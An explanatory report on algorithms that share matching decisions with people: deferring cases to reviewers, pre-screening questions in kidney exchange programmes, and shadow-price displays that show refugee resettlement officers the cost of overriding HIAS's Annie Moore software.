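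This happened to help CoMatch in the experiment, but it may not with real data. Where the average chance was above 0.44, patients' true chances were usually close to it. The combinations where patients almost always either came or stayed away had averages between 0.33 and 0.43. By keeping the high scores, the algorithm left participants most of the cases where the hidden number mattered.

Suppose the receptionist in the three-patient example knows that E has changed jobs and now has a chance of 0.9 in slot 3 but only 0.1 in the others. The model is right about F and G. The best matching puts E in slot 3, F in slot 1 and G in slot 2, for a total of 2.0. But E has the highest score, so CoMatch would defer E last. With $b=1$ the receptionist places only G, and the true total is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.2. With $b=2$ the true total is at most 0.6. The receptionist can choose E's slot only with $b=3$.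 If the system had instead placed F and deferred E and G, the receptionist could have reached 2.0 with two deferrals. When many pools are like this, UCB1 can respond only by deferring everyone, which is a problem when reviewers have little time.

The drop at $b=2$ also occurs because the program adds up the benefit of only the system's own placements, so the needs of deferred people don't affect its choice. It makes only one placement and puts E in slot 1, because 0.9 is higher than 0.85. F then has at best a 0.2 chance instead of 0.8. As in the two-slot clinic, an early placement takes a slot that someone else needs much more, but here the best total would fall from 1.95 to 1.4 even if the model were right about all three patients.

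One remedy would be to solve the full matching first, then defer $b$ people to the reviewer along with the places it assigned them. The reviewer could always restore the original plan, so deferring people would not by itself make the matching worse. The system would still need a way to choose whom to defer, and the experiment didn't test this remedy.

When a pool fills every place, deferring $b$ people leaves exactly $b$ places, so the reviewer can only decide who gets which place. The participants also couldn't see or change the system's placements. An officer who could see them might notice that swapping a deferred patient with a placed one would help both.

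### Choosing the cases

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future work could choose which decisions to defer, not just how many. No published method seems to make this choice jointly for a matching yet. A pool of 20 people has 21 possible values of $b$, but more than a million possible sets of people to defer. A bandit algorithm can't try them all, so a system would need to predict how well a reviewer would do with a given set of people and places.

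*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* proves that when a reviewer can take only a fixed share of cases, the best ones to hand over are those where the reviewer's advantage over the model is largest. In the example, this rule would select E, whom CoMatch defers last. However, the proof assumes that the advantage is a fixed property of each case, whereas the receptionist's advantage on E disappears if slot 3 is taken.

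Another approach is to defer a case only if the model's uncertainty could change the decision. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, apply it to kidneys from deceased donors. Their system decides whether to offer a kidney to patients in the usual order or to flag it for placement out of sequence, because it might otherwise go to waste. It estimates the probability $p$ that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping to the order costs 1 if nobody accepts in time, and leaving it costs $\beta$ if somebody would have. The expected costs are $1-p$ and $\beta p$, so keeping to the order is better when

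$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}.$$

Pollack and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which puts the threshold at two thirds. Two interpretable models each give a range of plausible values for $p$. A model abstains if its range includes the threshold, as 0.64 to 0.69 does. A range of 0.70 to 0.95 is more uncertain, but all of it is above the threshold, so the kidney should stay in sequence. The system defers a kidney when both models abstain or they recommend different actions. It deferred 1,393 of 21,574 test kidneys, or 6.5 percent.

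In the test, a more complex model took the place of the human reviewer, so the results don't show whether people would do better on the kidneys left to them. The system also handles each kidney separately. It applies the same penalty for leaving the sequence regardless of which patients lose their turn and whether another suitable kidney is likely to become available for them soon.

In a matching, the equivalent would be to defer people whose place could change within the range of plausible predictions. A system could find them by solving the matching for many plausible versions of the data, as Charlin and colleagues did to choose their questions, and then keep their places open for the reviewer. It would still miss someone like E if the model understated the uncertainty in its prediction.

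Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, adapt the amount of deferral to each task by training a rule that sets the point where an expert takes over from the model. CoMatch, by contrast, learns one $b$ for all pools. One of Rayan and Tewari's tasks is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The choices are coupled because the cities already visited limit the rest of the tour. They found that handing over part of a tour gave a better balance between expert use and tour quality than handing over all of it or none.

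They also study experts who make one uncertain choice at a time, with the model continuing from there. This can stop an early mistake from spoiling the later choices. In a matching, a person could settle one placement and let the solver rearrange the others. But the experts in these experiments were optimisation software and larger models rather than people, and a tour has a natural order that a pool of patients lacks.

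*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) has the person make every decision, but only from options that an AI agent rates highly, so the cases don't have to be divided between them. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a wildfire game, choosing one burning tile at a time to put out. The agent scored the burning tiles from 0 to 1, and players could choose only tiles that scored within $\varepsilon$ of the best. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, the agent in effect decides, and when it is 1, the player can choose any burning tile. With the best $\varepsilon$, around 0.1, players did 29.65 percent better than people playing alone and 2.31 percent better than the agent alone, on a score based on the number of tiles that caught fire.

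This design learns faster than CoMatch's bandit. UCB1 treats $b=17$ and $b=18$ as unrelated options, so it doesn't use results for one to estimate the other. Straitouri and colleagues add a little randomness to the choice of tiles so that average performance changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm can then rule out whole ranges of $\varepsilon$ after trying a few values. However, the gain over the agent was small and was measured in a single game.

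To narrow the options in a matching, the system would have to offer the officer a few complete matchings to choose from, each with a predicted total close to the best. If it narrowed the options for each family separately, two families could both have the last opening in the same town on their lists. Choosing among complete matchings would also let the officer use what they know about any of the families, including those CoMatch would have placed by itself.

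All these methods leave decisions to a person, but sometimes it is better to ask the person for information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the model sees one fact about a case and the expert sees another. A model with both facts predicts perfectly, but a system that can only choose between the model's prediction and the expert's does worse. The hospital experiment is an extreme case, because the participants' extra knowledge was already a table of numbers, which the interface displayed as shades of green. Given that table before any match was fixed, the solver could have found the best matching for all 20 patients by itself. A real receptionist's knowledge is seldom in that form, so someone would first have to ask the receptionist for it.

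## When should people be asked before the matching is made?

Asking takes time, so an agency has to decide which questions to ask before it runs the matching. Kidney exchange programmes face this decision regularly, because surgeons and patients refuse many of the transplants the algorithm proposes.

### Pairs, cycles and chains

Around 40 percent of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they hope to help, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). An incompatible donor and patient can join an exchange programme as a pair. In the simplest exchange, two pairs swap, so each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. In a three-way cycle, donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1. A pair can take part in only one exchange, so choosing one exchange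 rules out every other exchange that includes any of the same pairs.

The programme carries out a matching run at regular intervals. Preliminary tests identify the possible transplants, and a solver picks a set of exchanges, often the one with the most transplants. Hospitals examine the proposed transplants closely only after the solver has picked them. Surgeons consider the donor's age and medical history, and a laboratory does a crossmatch, which mixes blood from the donor and the patient to check for a reaction.

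A single refusal at this stage cancels every transplant in a cycle. Suppose patient 2's surgeon refuses donor 1's kidney. Patient 2 gets no kidney, so donor 2 doesn't give one to patient 3, and donor 3 doesn't give one to patient 1. Many programmes perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Otherwise, donor 3 could withdraw after patient 3 had received a kidney, and patient 1 would be left without one even though donor 1 had already given theirs. Long cycles are more likely to fail and harder to schedule, so many programmes limit their length.

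Chains are less fragile. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to the first patient without asking for one in return. That patient's donor gives to the second patient, and so on, until the last donor gives to someone on the general waiting list or waits to start another chain. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one, so the operations don't have to be simultaneous. If one transplant falls through, the ones before it can still go ahead, although some programmes cancel the whole chain.

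### How often exchanges fail

Most offers failed in a national kidney exchange pilot run by the OPTN, the American transplant network. Booker, Leishman and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Pre-Screening on OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program*, counted 2,178 offers to patients in exchange pairs from 2015 to 2019. Only 206 offers, or 9.5 percent, led to a transplant, while 47 percent ended in a refusal and another 43.5 percent fell through because of a refusal elsewhere in the exchange. Even among offers that the patient's own side accepted, more than four in five did not lead to a transplant.

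The losses multiply because every transplant in a cycle must be acceptable. If 53 percent of offers are acceptable and the decisions are independent, all three transplants in a three-way cycle are acceptable only 15 percent of the time (0.53³). *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Gauntt and Toll, 2022) reports that half of the exchanges the pilot identified in its first decade were three-way, and that the success rate was around 10 percent from 2016 onwards.

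Leishman, Stewart and colleagues (2015), in *Reasons for Match Offer Refusals and Efforts to Reduce Them*, studied 332 offers that failed in the first nine months of 2014. The patient's hospital had accepted 172 of them and refused the other 160. Of the refusals, 34.4 percent involved the donor's age, medical history or similar concerns, 32.6 percent involved the crossmatch, and 21.9 percent involved the patient, most notably because another exchange programme had made a competing offer.

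Exchanges fail much less often in Britain. The *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) from NHSBT, the national blood and transplant service, shows that 71 percent of the transplants identified between April 2021 and March 2025 went ahead. Of the 810 patients who received a kidney this way, 518 did so through chains. The rate fell from 85 percent in the January and April 2022 matching runs to 65 percent in the January 2023 run, and NHSBT's *Living donor kidney transplant update* (2023) attributes part of the fall to COVID-19 and constraints at particular hospitals.

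Competition may explain some of the difference between the countries. McElfresh, Sandholm and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* that American pairs can register with several programmes at once. An exchange can then collapse because one of its patients has accepted a kidney elsewhere.

### What a question is worth

Suppose pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, and each swap has an independent 0.5 chance of being acceptable to everyone involved. If the programme proposes one swap without asking, it can expect 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 transplants.

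Now suppose it first asks about the swap with pair 1. If the answer is yes, two patients get kidneys. If the answer is no, the programme proposes the swap with pair 3, which still has a 0.5 chance. The expected number of transplants is

$$0.5\times 2+0.5\times(0.5\times 2)=1.5.$$

One question therefore adds half a transplant on average. Asking about pair 3's swap as well adds nothing more, because the programme doesn't need that swap if pair 1's is acceptable and will propose it anyway if pair 1's isn't.

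A question has no value if its answer can't change the matching, as with patient C at the clinic. The same would be true here if pair 3 weren't in the pool. An early refusal might save the hospitals some work, but it wouldn't lead to a transplant.

The gain in the example comes entirely from refusals, because a refusal makes the programme switch to a swap it wouldn't otherwise have tried. If pair 1's swap had a 0.95 chance of being acceptable, asking about it would add only 0.05 transplants, since the programme would rarely need to switch. If the chance were 0.1, the programme would normally propose pair 3's swap, and asking about pair 1's would add 0.1 transplants. Asking is most useful when the answer is in real doubt and a good alternative is available.

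### How few questions are enough

In a large pool, each pair may have dozens of potential partners. In *Ignorance is Almost Bliss*, Blum, Dickerson and colleagues (2014) asked how many of the possible swaps a programme needs to test. They report that patients in major programmes pass the crossmatch about 30 percent of the time on average. Both patients must pass for a swap to go ahead, so if a programme paired everyone up and tested one swap for each pair, about 9 percent of patients would get a kidney. Testing every possible swap would find the best matching but be impractical.

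Blum and colleagues represent each pair as a point and each possible swap as a line between two points. Each swap is acceptable with probability at least $p$, independently of the others, and testing a swap shows for certain whether it is acceptable. They compare their algorithm with the omniscient optimum, the largest matching the programme could make if it had tested every swap.

In each round, the algorithm finds the best matching on the assumption that every untested swap would pass. It compares this with the best matching that uses only confirmed swaps, then tests the swaps that could improve the confirmed matching.

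For example, suppose tests have confirmed a swap between pairs 2 and 3, while pairs 1 and 4 have no partner. If pair 1 might be able to swap with pair 2, and pair 3 with pair 4, the algorithm tests both swaps. If both pass, they replace the original swap, and four patients get kidneys instead of two.

When the confirmed matching is far from the best one, there must be many short improvements of this kind that share no pairs. Because they are short, each has a reasonable chance of passing all its tests. Each round therefore closes, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, whatever the size of the pool.

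Blum and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the omniscient optimum, on average, after

$$R=\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{p^{2/\varepsilon}}$$

rounds. Each pair has at most one swap tested per round, so $R$ also limits the number of tests per pair. The remarkable thing about this formula is that the number of pairs doesn't appear in it. A programme could grow from a hundred pairs to a million without needing more tests for each pair.

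However, with $p=0.5$, guaranteeing half of the optimum takes about 22 rounds, and guaranteeing 90 percent takes more than three million. Testing every possible swap in a real pool would take far fewer tests per pair than that. So the theorem shows that the required number of tests doesn't grow with the pool, but it doesn't help a real programme decide how many tests to do.

Their experiments are more useful for that. They simulated pools of 250 pairs where each transplant had a 50 percent chance of failing, and allowed only two-way swaps. Without testing, the matching achieved 29.8 percent of the omniscient optimum. One round of tests raised this to 50.6 percent, and five rounds to 84.0 percent. When they also allowed three-way cycles, five rounds raised the result from 22.2 to 69.3 percent.

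They also simulated failures in data from the first 169 matching runs of the American pilot programme. Five rounds achieved more than 90 percent of the optimum for swaps alone at every failure rate they tried, and more than 75 percent when they included chains.

In these experiments, the programme chose all its tests in advance and ran them together. Adapting each round to earlier results made no significant difference, which matters because waiting for several rounds of answers would delay transplants. Blum and colleagues could prove only that their one-round algorithm achieves about half of the optimum. In *Stochastic Matching with Few Queries*, Behnezhad, Derakhshan and Hajiaghayi (2020) later proved that one round can come as close to the optimum as desired.

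These near-optimal guarantees apply only to swaps. With three-way cycles, Blum and colleagues' guarantee falls to about two thirds of the optimum. The theory also assumes that any swap that passes its test will go ahead, and that refusals are independent. In practice, one surgeon may turn down every donor over a certain age, and a patient who has become too ill for surgery must refuse every donor.

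### Choosing questions under a fixed policy

Blum and colleagues let the programme choose the best matching once it has the answers. McElfresh and colleagues study programmes that can't change how they match, because law or policy fixes the algorithm. Most programmes weight each transplant by priority points and choose the exchanges with the highest total weight, without considering the chance that a transplant will fail. A programme with a fixed algorithm can still pre-screen, which means asking hospitals before the run whether they would accept particular transplants.

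McElfresh and colleagues estimate the value of a set of questions by simulating the answers. For each combination of answers, they remove the refused transplants and run the programme's matching algorithm. They calculate the expected weight of the resulting exchanges, allowing for refusals after the run. If one transplant in a cycle fails, the whole cycle counts as zero, but in a chain the transplants before the failure still count.

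Let $Q$ be the set of questions, $r$ the answers, $M(r)$ the matching that the policy produces after those answers, and $M_0$ the matching without any questions. If $W$ is the expected weight, then the value of asking is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[W(M(r)\mid Q,r)\big]-W(M_0).$$

This is like the value of asking at the clinic, except that a fixed policy replaces the best possible matching.

Even a programme with only 50 possible transplants and time for five questions has more than two million sets of questions to choose from. McElfresh and colleagues' simplest method is greedy. It picks the question with the highest estimated value, then the one that adds the most to the first, and continues until it reaches the limit on questions. This is practical because solvers can match a realistic pool in a fraction of a second.

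A greedy method can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose pair 2's swap with pair 1 has a 0.5 chance of going ahead, and its swap with pair 3 needs the approval of two surgeons, who each accept with probability 0.5. If the programme asks only one of them and gets a yes, pair 3's swap also has a 0.5 chance, so switching to it gains nothing. But if the programme asks both, there is a 0.25 chance that both accept, and it can then count on two transplants instead of an expected one. Asking both surgeons therefore adds 0.25 expected transplants.

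McElfresh and colleagues therefore also tried a tree search, which explores combinations of questions, but the greedy method did almost as well. They compared the greedy method with exhaustive search on 300 small random pools, with a budget of three questions. Its result was within 0.1 percent of the best possible in 276 pools and never more than 2.8 percent below it.

### When more screening hurts

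Under a fixed policy, asking more questions can make the outcome worse. McElfresh and colleagues prove this with an example of three possible exchanges. Each transplant has a 0.5 chance of success without screening, and one transplant in the third exchange has extra priority.

| Exchange | Weight | Chance that all transplants succeed | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs A and B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
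| Pairs C, D and F | 3 | 1/8 | 0.375 |
| Pairs B, C and E | 3.5 | 1/8 | 0.4375 |

The third exchange shares a pair with each of the others. Without screening, the policy therefore chooses the first two, which have a total weight of 5 and an expected weight of 0.875.

Now suppose the programme asks about the transplant from donor C to patient D. If the answer is yes, it keeps the same plan, and the expected weight rises to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. If the answer is no, the exchange between C, D and F is impossible. The policy then chooses the exchange between B, C and E, which has a weight of 3.5, over the exchange between A and B, which has a weight of 2 but a higher expected weight. The average over the two answers is (1.25 + 0.4375)/2 = 0.84375, which is less than 0.875.

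The policy is at fault because it ignores the chance of failure. A failure-aware policy, which maximises expected weight, would choose A and B after the refusal. The average would then be (1.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.875, so asking would do no harm. McElfresh and colleagues prove that more screening never lowers the expected result under a failure-aware policy, as long as failures are independent and asking doesn't make a transplant more likely to fail.

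They then tested the methods on 324 real pools from 2010 to 2019, again with simulated refusals. In a simple version, hospitals refused half of the transplants they screened, and every transplant they accepted succeeded. A more realistic version used refusal rates of 25 to 43 percent. For most patients in that version, a transplant succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time if the hospital had already accepted it in screening, and 80 to 90 percent of the time if the hospital had not been asked. For highly sensitised patients, whose antibodies react to many donors, it succeeded 20 to 50 percent of the time if the hospital had accepted it and 0 to 20 percent if the hospital had not been asked.

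The table gives the change in expected weight compared with no screening. In each pool, every method used as many questions as Blum and colleagues' method required.

| Method | Simple version, median | Realistic version, 10th percentile | Realistic version, median | Realistic version, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +64% | +2% | +47% | +344% |
| Tree search | +67% | +5% | +45% | +344% |
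| Blum and colleagues | +45% | −27% | +12% | +224% |
| Random questions | +10% | −11% | 0% | +63% |

In the realistic version, random questions didn't change the expected weight of the matching in the median pool, while the same number of well-chosen questions raised it by nearly half. The choice of questions therefore matters more than doing some screening. Blum and colleagues' method did worse partly because its choice of questions doesn't depend on the weight of the final matching. It lowered the expected weight by at least 27 percent in a tenth of the pools.

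Changing the policy instead of asking questions helped much less. A failure-aware policy without screening raised the median by only 9 percent in the simple version. This makes sense because such a policy can avoid risky exchanges but can't reveal which of them would work.

### Replanning after a refusal

A programme can also wait for a refusal and then repair the plan, an approach researchers call recourse. In the example with three pairs, it could propose the swap with pair 1 and, after a refusal, propose the swap with pair 3. The expected number of transplants would again be 1.5. Recourse does as well as asking first, as long as the alternative is still available.

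However, pair 3 may join another exchange before the refusal, or its patient may become too ill for surgery. If there is a 40 percent chance of losing the pair this way, replanning yields only 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 transplants. Asking before the run avoids this loss because nobody has committed to anything yet.

*Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) distinguishes three approaches. With no recourse, a cycle goes ahead in full or not at all. Internal recourse looks for a smaller cycle among the pairs in the failed one. Subset recourse rearranges a broader group of pairs, which may include several cycles.

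Internal recourse can double the expected number of transplants. Suppose each transplant in the cycle of pairs 1, 2 and 3 has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable. The full cycle goes ahead one time in eight, for an expected 0.375 transplants. Now suppose donor 2 could also give to patient 1, again with a 0.5 chance. Pairs 1 and 2 may then still be able to swap if a transplant involving pair 3 fails. The chance that the full cycle fails but this swap works is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The swap would save two transplants, which adds another 0.375 and brings the expected total to 0.75.

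Programmes can plan for such repairs in advance. The Spanish programme, as Barkel and colleagues describe it, first finds the plans with the most transplants. Among these, it prefers plans with more separate, and therefore shorter, exchanges. It then prefers plans with more cross-arcs, which are extra possible transplants like the one from donor 2 to patient 1. *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (2022) goes further by choosing the first plan and its possible repairs together. Otherwise, a programme may choose a plan that looks good but is hard to repair.

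Speed is important too. The British scheme has only four matching runs a year, according to NHSBT's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme*, so a pair whose exchange can't be repaired may wait three months for another chance. In the United States, OPTN's *Update kidney paired donation policy* proposes shorter deadlines for evaluating offers, which would let programmes discover refusals while more alternatives are still open.

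One advantage of replanning is that clinicians examine only transplants the solver has proposed. With pre-screening, they may carefully review a donor whom the solver then matches with someone else. It therefore makes sense to ask beforehand about the few transplants where a late refusal would do the most damage, and to rely on replanning for the rest.

### The cost and reliability of early answers

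The main practical objection to asking early is that it takes clinicians' time and the answers may not last. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that crossmatches cost money, that a laboratory can take only so much blood from one person, and that the results become less accurate with time. They reply that five rounds or fewer are affordable. A programme could collect enough blood for every test at once and send it to a central laboratory. Most of these tests are very fast, so the laboratory could complete several rounds in a day.

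This is a good reply for blood tests, but a surgeon can't review donors in bulk that way. In the 2014 data, concerns about the donor caused about as many refusals as crossmatches did. McElfresh and colleagues' method is a better reply for these concerns because it needs fewer questions. It can also identify transplants that don't fit into any permitted cycle or chain, so nobody has to review them.

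The American pilot programme already had a pre-screening tool that let hospitals accept or refuse possible donors for each patient before a run. The algorithm never matched a patient with a donor their hospital had refused. Screening was optional except for patients whose antibodies ruled out at least 90 percent of donors.

Booker and colleagues found that 11.4 percent of offers that hospitals had accepted in advance led to a transplant, compared with 7.2 percent of unscreened offers. The refusal rate was 42 percent for offers accepted in advance and 52.9 percent for unscreened offers. Some of this difference may come from which hospitals and patients used advance screening. Hospitals that screen voluntarily may be more committed to the programme, while compulsory screening brings in patients who are especially hard to match.

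A refusal rate of 42 percent after an early yes is a serious problem. McElfresh and colleagues' realistic simulation assumes that at least 90 percent of accepted transplants succeed for most patients, so its estimated gains are probably too high for a programme like the pilot. But even unreliable answers can be useful. In the example with three pairs, suppose an early yes holds only 80 percent of the time and an early no is final. For the swap with pair 1 to keep its overall 0.5 chance, the probability of an early yes must be 0.625. The expected number of transplants is then

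$$0.625\times 0.8\times 2+0.375\times 0.5\times 2=1.375.$$

Asking still adds 0.375 transplants, compared with 0.5 when the answers are reliable. Comparing early acceptances with unscreened offers also leaves out the gain from early refusals, which let the algorithm build exchanges with donors hospitals are more likely to accept.

Early answers are probably most reliable when they concern facts that won't change. In Booker and colleagues' data, the clearest drop was in refusals over the donor's age, body size and medical history, which a surgeon can assess before the run. Refusals related to crossmatches also fell, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A patient's antibodies can change after the hospital has answered, and a competing offer can arrive, so it's better to ask about these shortly before the run or to have a replacement exchange ready.

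Getting hospitals to answer at all can take effort. Gauntt and Toll report that the pilot's success rate rose immediately after improvements such as emails reminding hospitals to pre-screen. But the programme also changed its rules on tissue compatibility, so the emails may not explain the whole increase.

Choosing questions by their expected value can also disadvantage the sickest patients. If a patient's transplants are very likely to fail, asking about them will seem worth little, so the programme may never ask. McElfresh and colleagues suggest using the same failure estimates for everyone to avoid this. Blum and colleagues suggest allowing more tests for pairs who are hard to match. Either change may lead to fewer transplants from the same number of questions, but it gives those patients a better chance of finding a donor.

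## How can an official see what an override costs other people?

Even when a programme chooses its questions well, an official will sometimes learn something after the software has proposed a matching and want to change it. The official can judge how the change would help the person whose case they are reviewing, but it is harder to judge how it would affect everyone else, especially in refugee resettlement, where the people who would lose a place may not arrive for months.

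Annie Moore, the placement software of the resettlement agency HIAS, gives officers an estimate of the loss to other people when they override it. A research team began building it in late 2017, and the doctoral student Narges Ahani designed nearly all of it, according to a letter of support from HIAS (2020). The first version, launched in May 2018, found the best matching for the current batch of families and ignored later ones. Staff could override its suggestions, and HIAS reported that they had more time for difficult cases, such as people with significant medical conditions. Ahani and colleagues then rebuilt the software to also consider refugees who will need places later in the year.

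### What a place is worth to someone else

Annie's employment score is the number of family members expected to find work soon after arriving at a location. A family might score 0.50 in town M and 0.40 in town N. Considering this family alone, the first version of Annie would have chosen M. But when most families score highest in the same town, early arrivals fill it, including some who would have done almost as well elsewhere, and later families who need that town much more can't go there.

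To avoid this, the software has to compare what a family gains from a location with what later arrivals lose. Let $s_i$ be the number of people in family $i$, $F$ the cases still to come this year, and $c$ the list of places remaining at each location. Write $\mathrm{OPT}(F,c)$ for the highest total score that the future cases could achieve with those places. If family $i$ goes to location $r$, the expected total for the rest of the year is

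$$u_{ir}+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{OPT}(F,\,c-s_i\mathbf{1}_r)\big],$$

where $c-s_i\mathbf{1}_r$ means that $s_i$ places at $r$ are gone. Now subtract $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{OPT}(F,c)]$, the expected future total if the family used no places at all. This number is the same for every location, so subtracting it doesn't change which location is best:

$$u_{ir}-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{OPT}(F,c)-\mathrm{OPT}(F,\,c-s_i\mathbf{1}_r)\big].$$

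The expectation is now the loss to future arrivals from the places that the family uses. For a refugee travelling alone, it is the expected shadow price of one place, $p_r$. For a family, Annie multiplies the price by the number of people and chooses the location with the highest adjusted score,

$$u_{ir}-s_i\,p_r.$$

Suppose that the places this family needs have a total price of 0.30 in M and 0.05 in N.

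| | Town M | Town N |
|---|---|---|
| Employment score | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Price of the places used | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Adjusted score | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Annie recommends N. An officer who moves the family to M raises its employment score by 0.10, but the family then uses places worth 0.25 more to other people, so the expected total falls by 0.15. The override is justified only if M is at least 0.25 better for the family than N. The model already estimates the difference at 0.10, so the officer needs information that adds at least another 0.15.

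The single-case rule leaves out a decision's effect on other people. Prices add an estimate of that effect, so the officer can again consider one family at a time.

### Prices from simulated arrivals

Nobody knows who will arrive later in the year, so Annie simulates the arrivals. It draws cases at random, allowing repeats, from those HIAS received in the previous six months until it reaches the number expected for the rest of the year. It then solves the assignment problem for these simulated cases and the remaining places.

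Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, whose solution gives the shadow prices. Here the dual is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{j} y_j+\sum_r c_r\,p_r\\
\text{subject to}\quad & y_j\ge u_{jr}-s_j\,p_r \quad\text{for every case } j \text{ and location } r,\\
& y_j,\,p_r\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

At the solution, $y_j$ is the best adjusted score that case $j$ can get anywhere, or zero if none is positive. A location with places to spare has a price of zero. If more cases would choose a location than it can take, its price is high enough that the cases that would gain least from it do as well elsewhere.

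For refugees travelling alone, the highest price that solves this problem for each location is exactly the loss from removing one place there. The software therefore gets every price from one linear program. A closely related earlier method solves a separate program for each location and each case, which would typically mean about 150 programs per batch at HIAS.

Annie repeats the simulation several times and averages the losses to later arrivals. For example, the loss from having fewer places in M might be 0.45 in one simulated future, 0.30 in another and 0.15 in a third, for an average of 0.30. In N, the losses might be 0.15, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.05. Running nine simulations took less than five seconds on a 2017 laptop, but it improved the median result over a single simulation by less than half a percent of the best possible total.

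The prices are only approximate for families. One reason is that the linear program may split a simulated family between two towns. Another is that the loss from giving up several places can exceed the price of one place times the number given up. Suppose M has two places left and two people will arrive later. One would gain 0.30 from going to M instead of their next-best town, and the other would gain 0.60. Giving up one place reduces the total gain by 0.30, because the other place can still go to the person who would gain 0.60. Giving up both reduces it by 0.90, but Annie's price for a family of two would be only 2 × 0.30 = 0.60.

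The error is usually small, because most affiliates have room for many more people than one family.

### What the officer sees

In Annie's interface, each family is a tile that an officer can drag from one location to another. The number on the tile is the family's employment score at its current location, and the background colour shows the adjusted score. The tile is green if the family's score exceeds the expected loss to later arrivals and red if the loss is larger. Darker shades mean a larger difference.

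When the officer picks up a family's tile, the other families fade and each location takes on the colour the tile would have there, so the officer can compare all the locations at once. An exclamation mark means that a location can't accommodate the family's nationality, language or size, or can't support a single parent.

The original interface showed only employment scores. Ahani and colleagues were concerned that, once the software planned for the whole year, this might encourage officers to use up the best places, leaving worse ones for later arrivals. In the example, the officer would see the family's score rise from 0.40 to 0.50 but would not see that the total had fallen.

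The colours show the loss, but not very clearly. Both towns are green for this family because both adjusted scores are positive. As the officer drags the tile from N to M, the number on it goes up and the green gets paler. The officer has to notice the change of shade and give it more weight than the number. Printing the change in the total, −0.15, next to the employment score would probably be clearer.

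The colours also apply only when one family moves and the rest of the batch stays put. If another family has M's last opening, the officer has to move that family too. Suppose its adjusted score is 0.10 lower in N than in M. Swapping the two families then lowers the total by 0.25 instead of 0.15. Annie already chooses the matching with the highest sum of adjusted scores, so no rearrangement of the batch can raise that total. The case for an override therefore has to rest on information the model lacks or outcomes it doesn't count.

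Ahani and colleagues tested the algorithm without any officers, so it remains unknown whether the colours lead to better overrides. HIAS's leadership did call the new version "a game-changer".

### Six years of past arrivals

Ahani and colleagues replayed HIAS's arrivals from fiscal years 2014 to 2019, with 1,670 to 4,150 refugees a year and 16 to 24 affiliates. They compared each method with the hindsight optimum, the best matching possible if every arrival were known in advance.

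When the algorithm was given the number of refugees who would arrive, but not who they would be, placing them by adjusted score achieved 98 to 99 percent of the hindsight optimum. Greedy placement, which ignores later arrivals, achieved 89 to 92 percent in every year except 2018, leaving 50 to 100 fewer refugees in work each year than the optimum. In 2018, when capacity was plentiful, greedy placement also reached 99 percent, so adjusting the scores could improve little.

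In other years, greedy placement's average score was higher than any other method's over the first quarter of arrivals, but clearly lower in the second half. To measure how quickly each method used up the valuable places, Ahani and colleagues weighted the remaining places by their shadow prices. When half the refugees had arrived, greedy placement had only 22 percent of this value left in 2016 and 17 percent in 2019. The price-based method used it up at a steady rate.

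The actual placements by HIAS's staff scored lower than the price-based method's in every year. Unlike the greedy method, staff didn't rush to fill the best places. In 2019 they began at close to the ideal rate but slowed about halfway through the year, leaving some valuable places empty. Ahani and colleagues suggest that staff may have been reluctant to use the last 9 percent of capacity, which they treated as a reserve. In 2016 staff used nearly all the valuable places, but their placements still scored lower throughout the year.

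These scores don't show that staff made worse decisions, because the test treats the model's own predictions as the truth. Suppose an officer knew that the family in the example had a relative in M who could find work for one of its members, so its true score there was 0.80. Moving the family to M would raise the true total by 0.15, because M would be worth 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and N is worth 0.35. The test would still record a loss of 0.15. An officer who acts on private knowledge can only lose points in such a comparison, however good the knowledge is.

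The comparison is also uneven because staff could overrule an incompatibility or get a capacity raised, and the algorithms weren't allowed to do either. Staff found a place for everybody, sometimes by doing one of these things, while the algorithms tended to leave a single-digit percentage of refugees without a place. The results are good evidence that placement using prices works better than greedy placement when both use the same predictions, but much weaker evidence that the software places refugees better than experienced officers do.

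### Correcting the forecast

Prices depend heavily on how many refugees are still to come. If few are coming, most places will stay empty and have a price of zero, but if many are coming, even places in ordinary towns become valuable.

HIAS sets its affiliates' capacities to total 110 percent of the refugees the government tells it to expect. Without other information, the algorithm therefore assumes that arrivals will fill about 91 percent (1/1.10) of capacity. In 2016 it would have planned for about 3,770 refugees, but 4,150 came. The best places were gone by the time the extra refugees arrived, and average scores dropped sharply.

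In 2017 the error went the other way because the new Trump administration cut refugee admissions, and arrivals filled only 65 percent of the original capacity. The algorithm reserved good places for people who never came, and total employment reached 95 percent of the best total possible with hindsight. When Ahani and colleagues updated the forecast at the point in the year when the government revised its numbers, employment rose to 97 percent of that best total.

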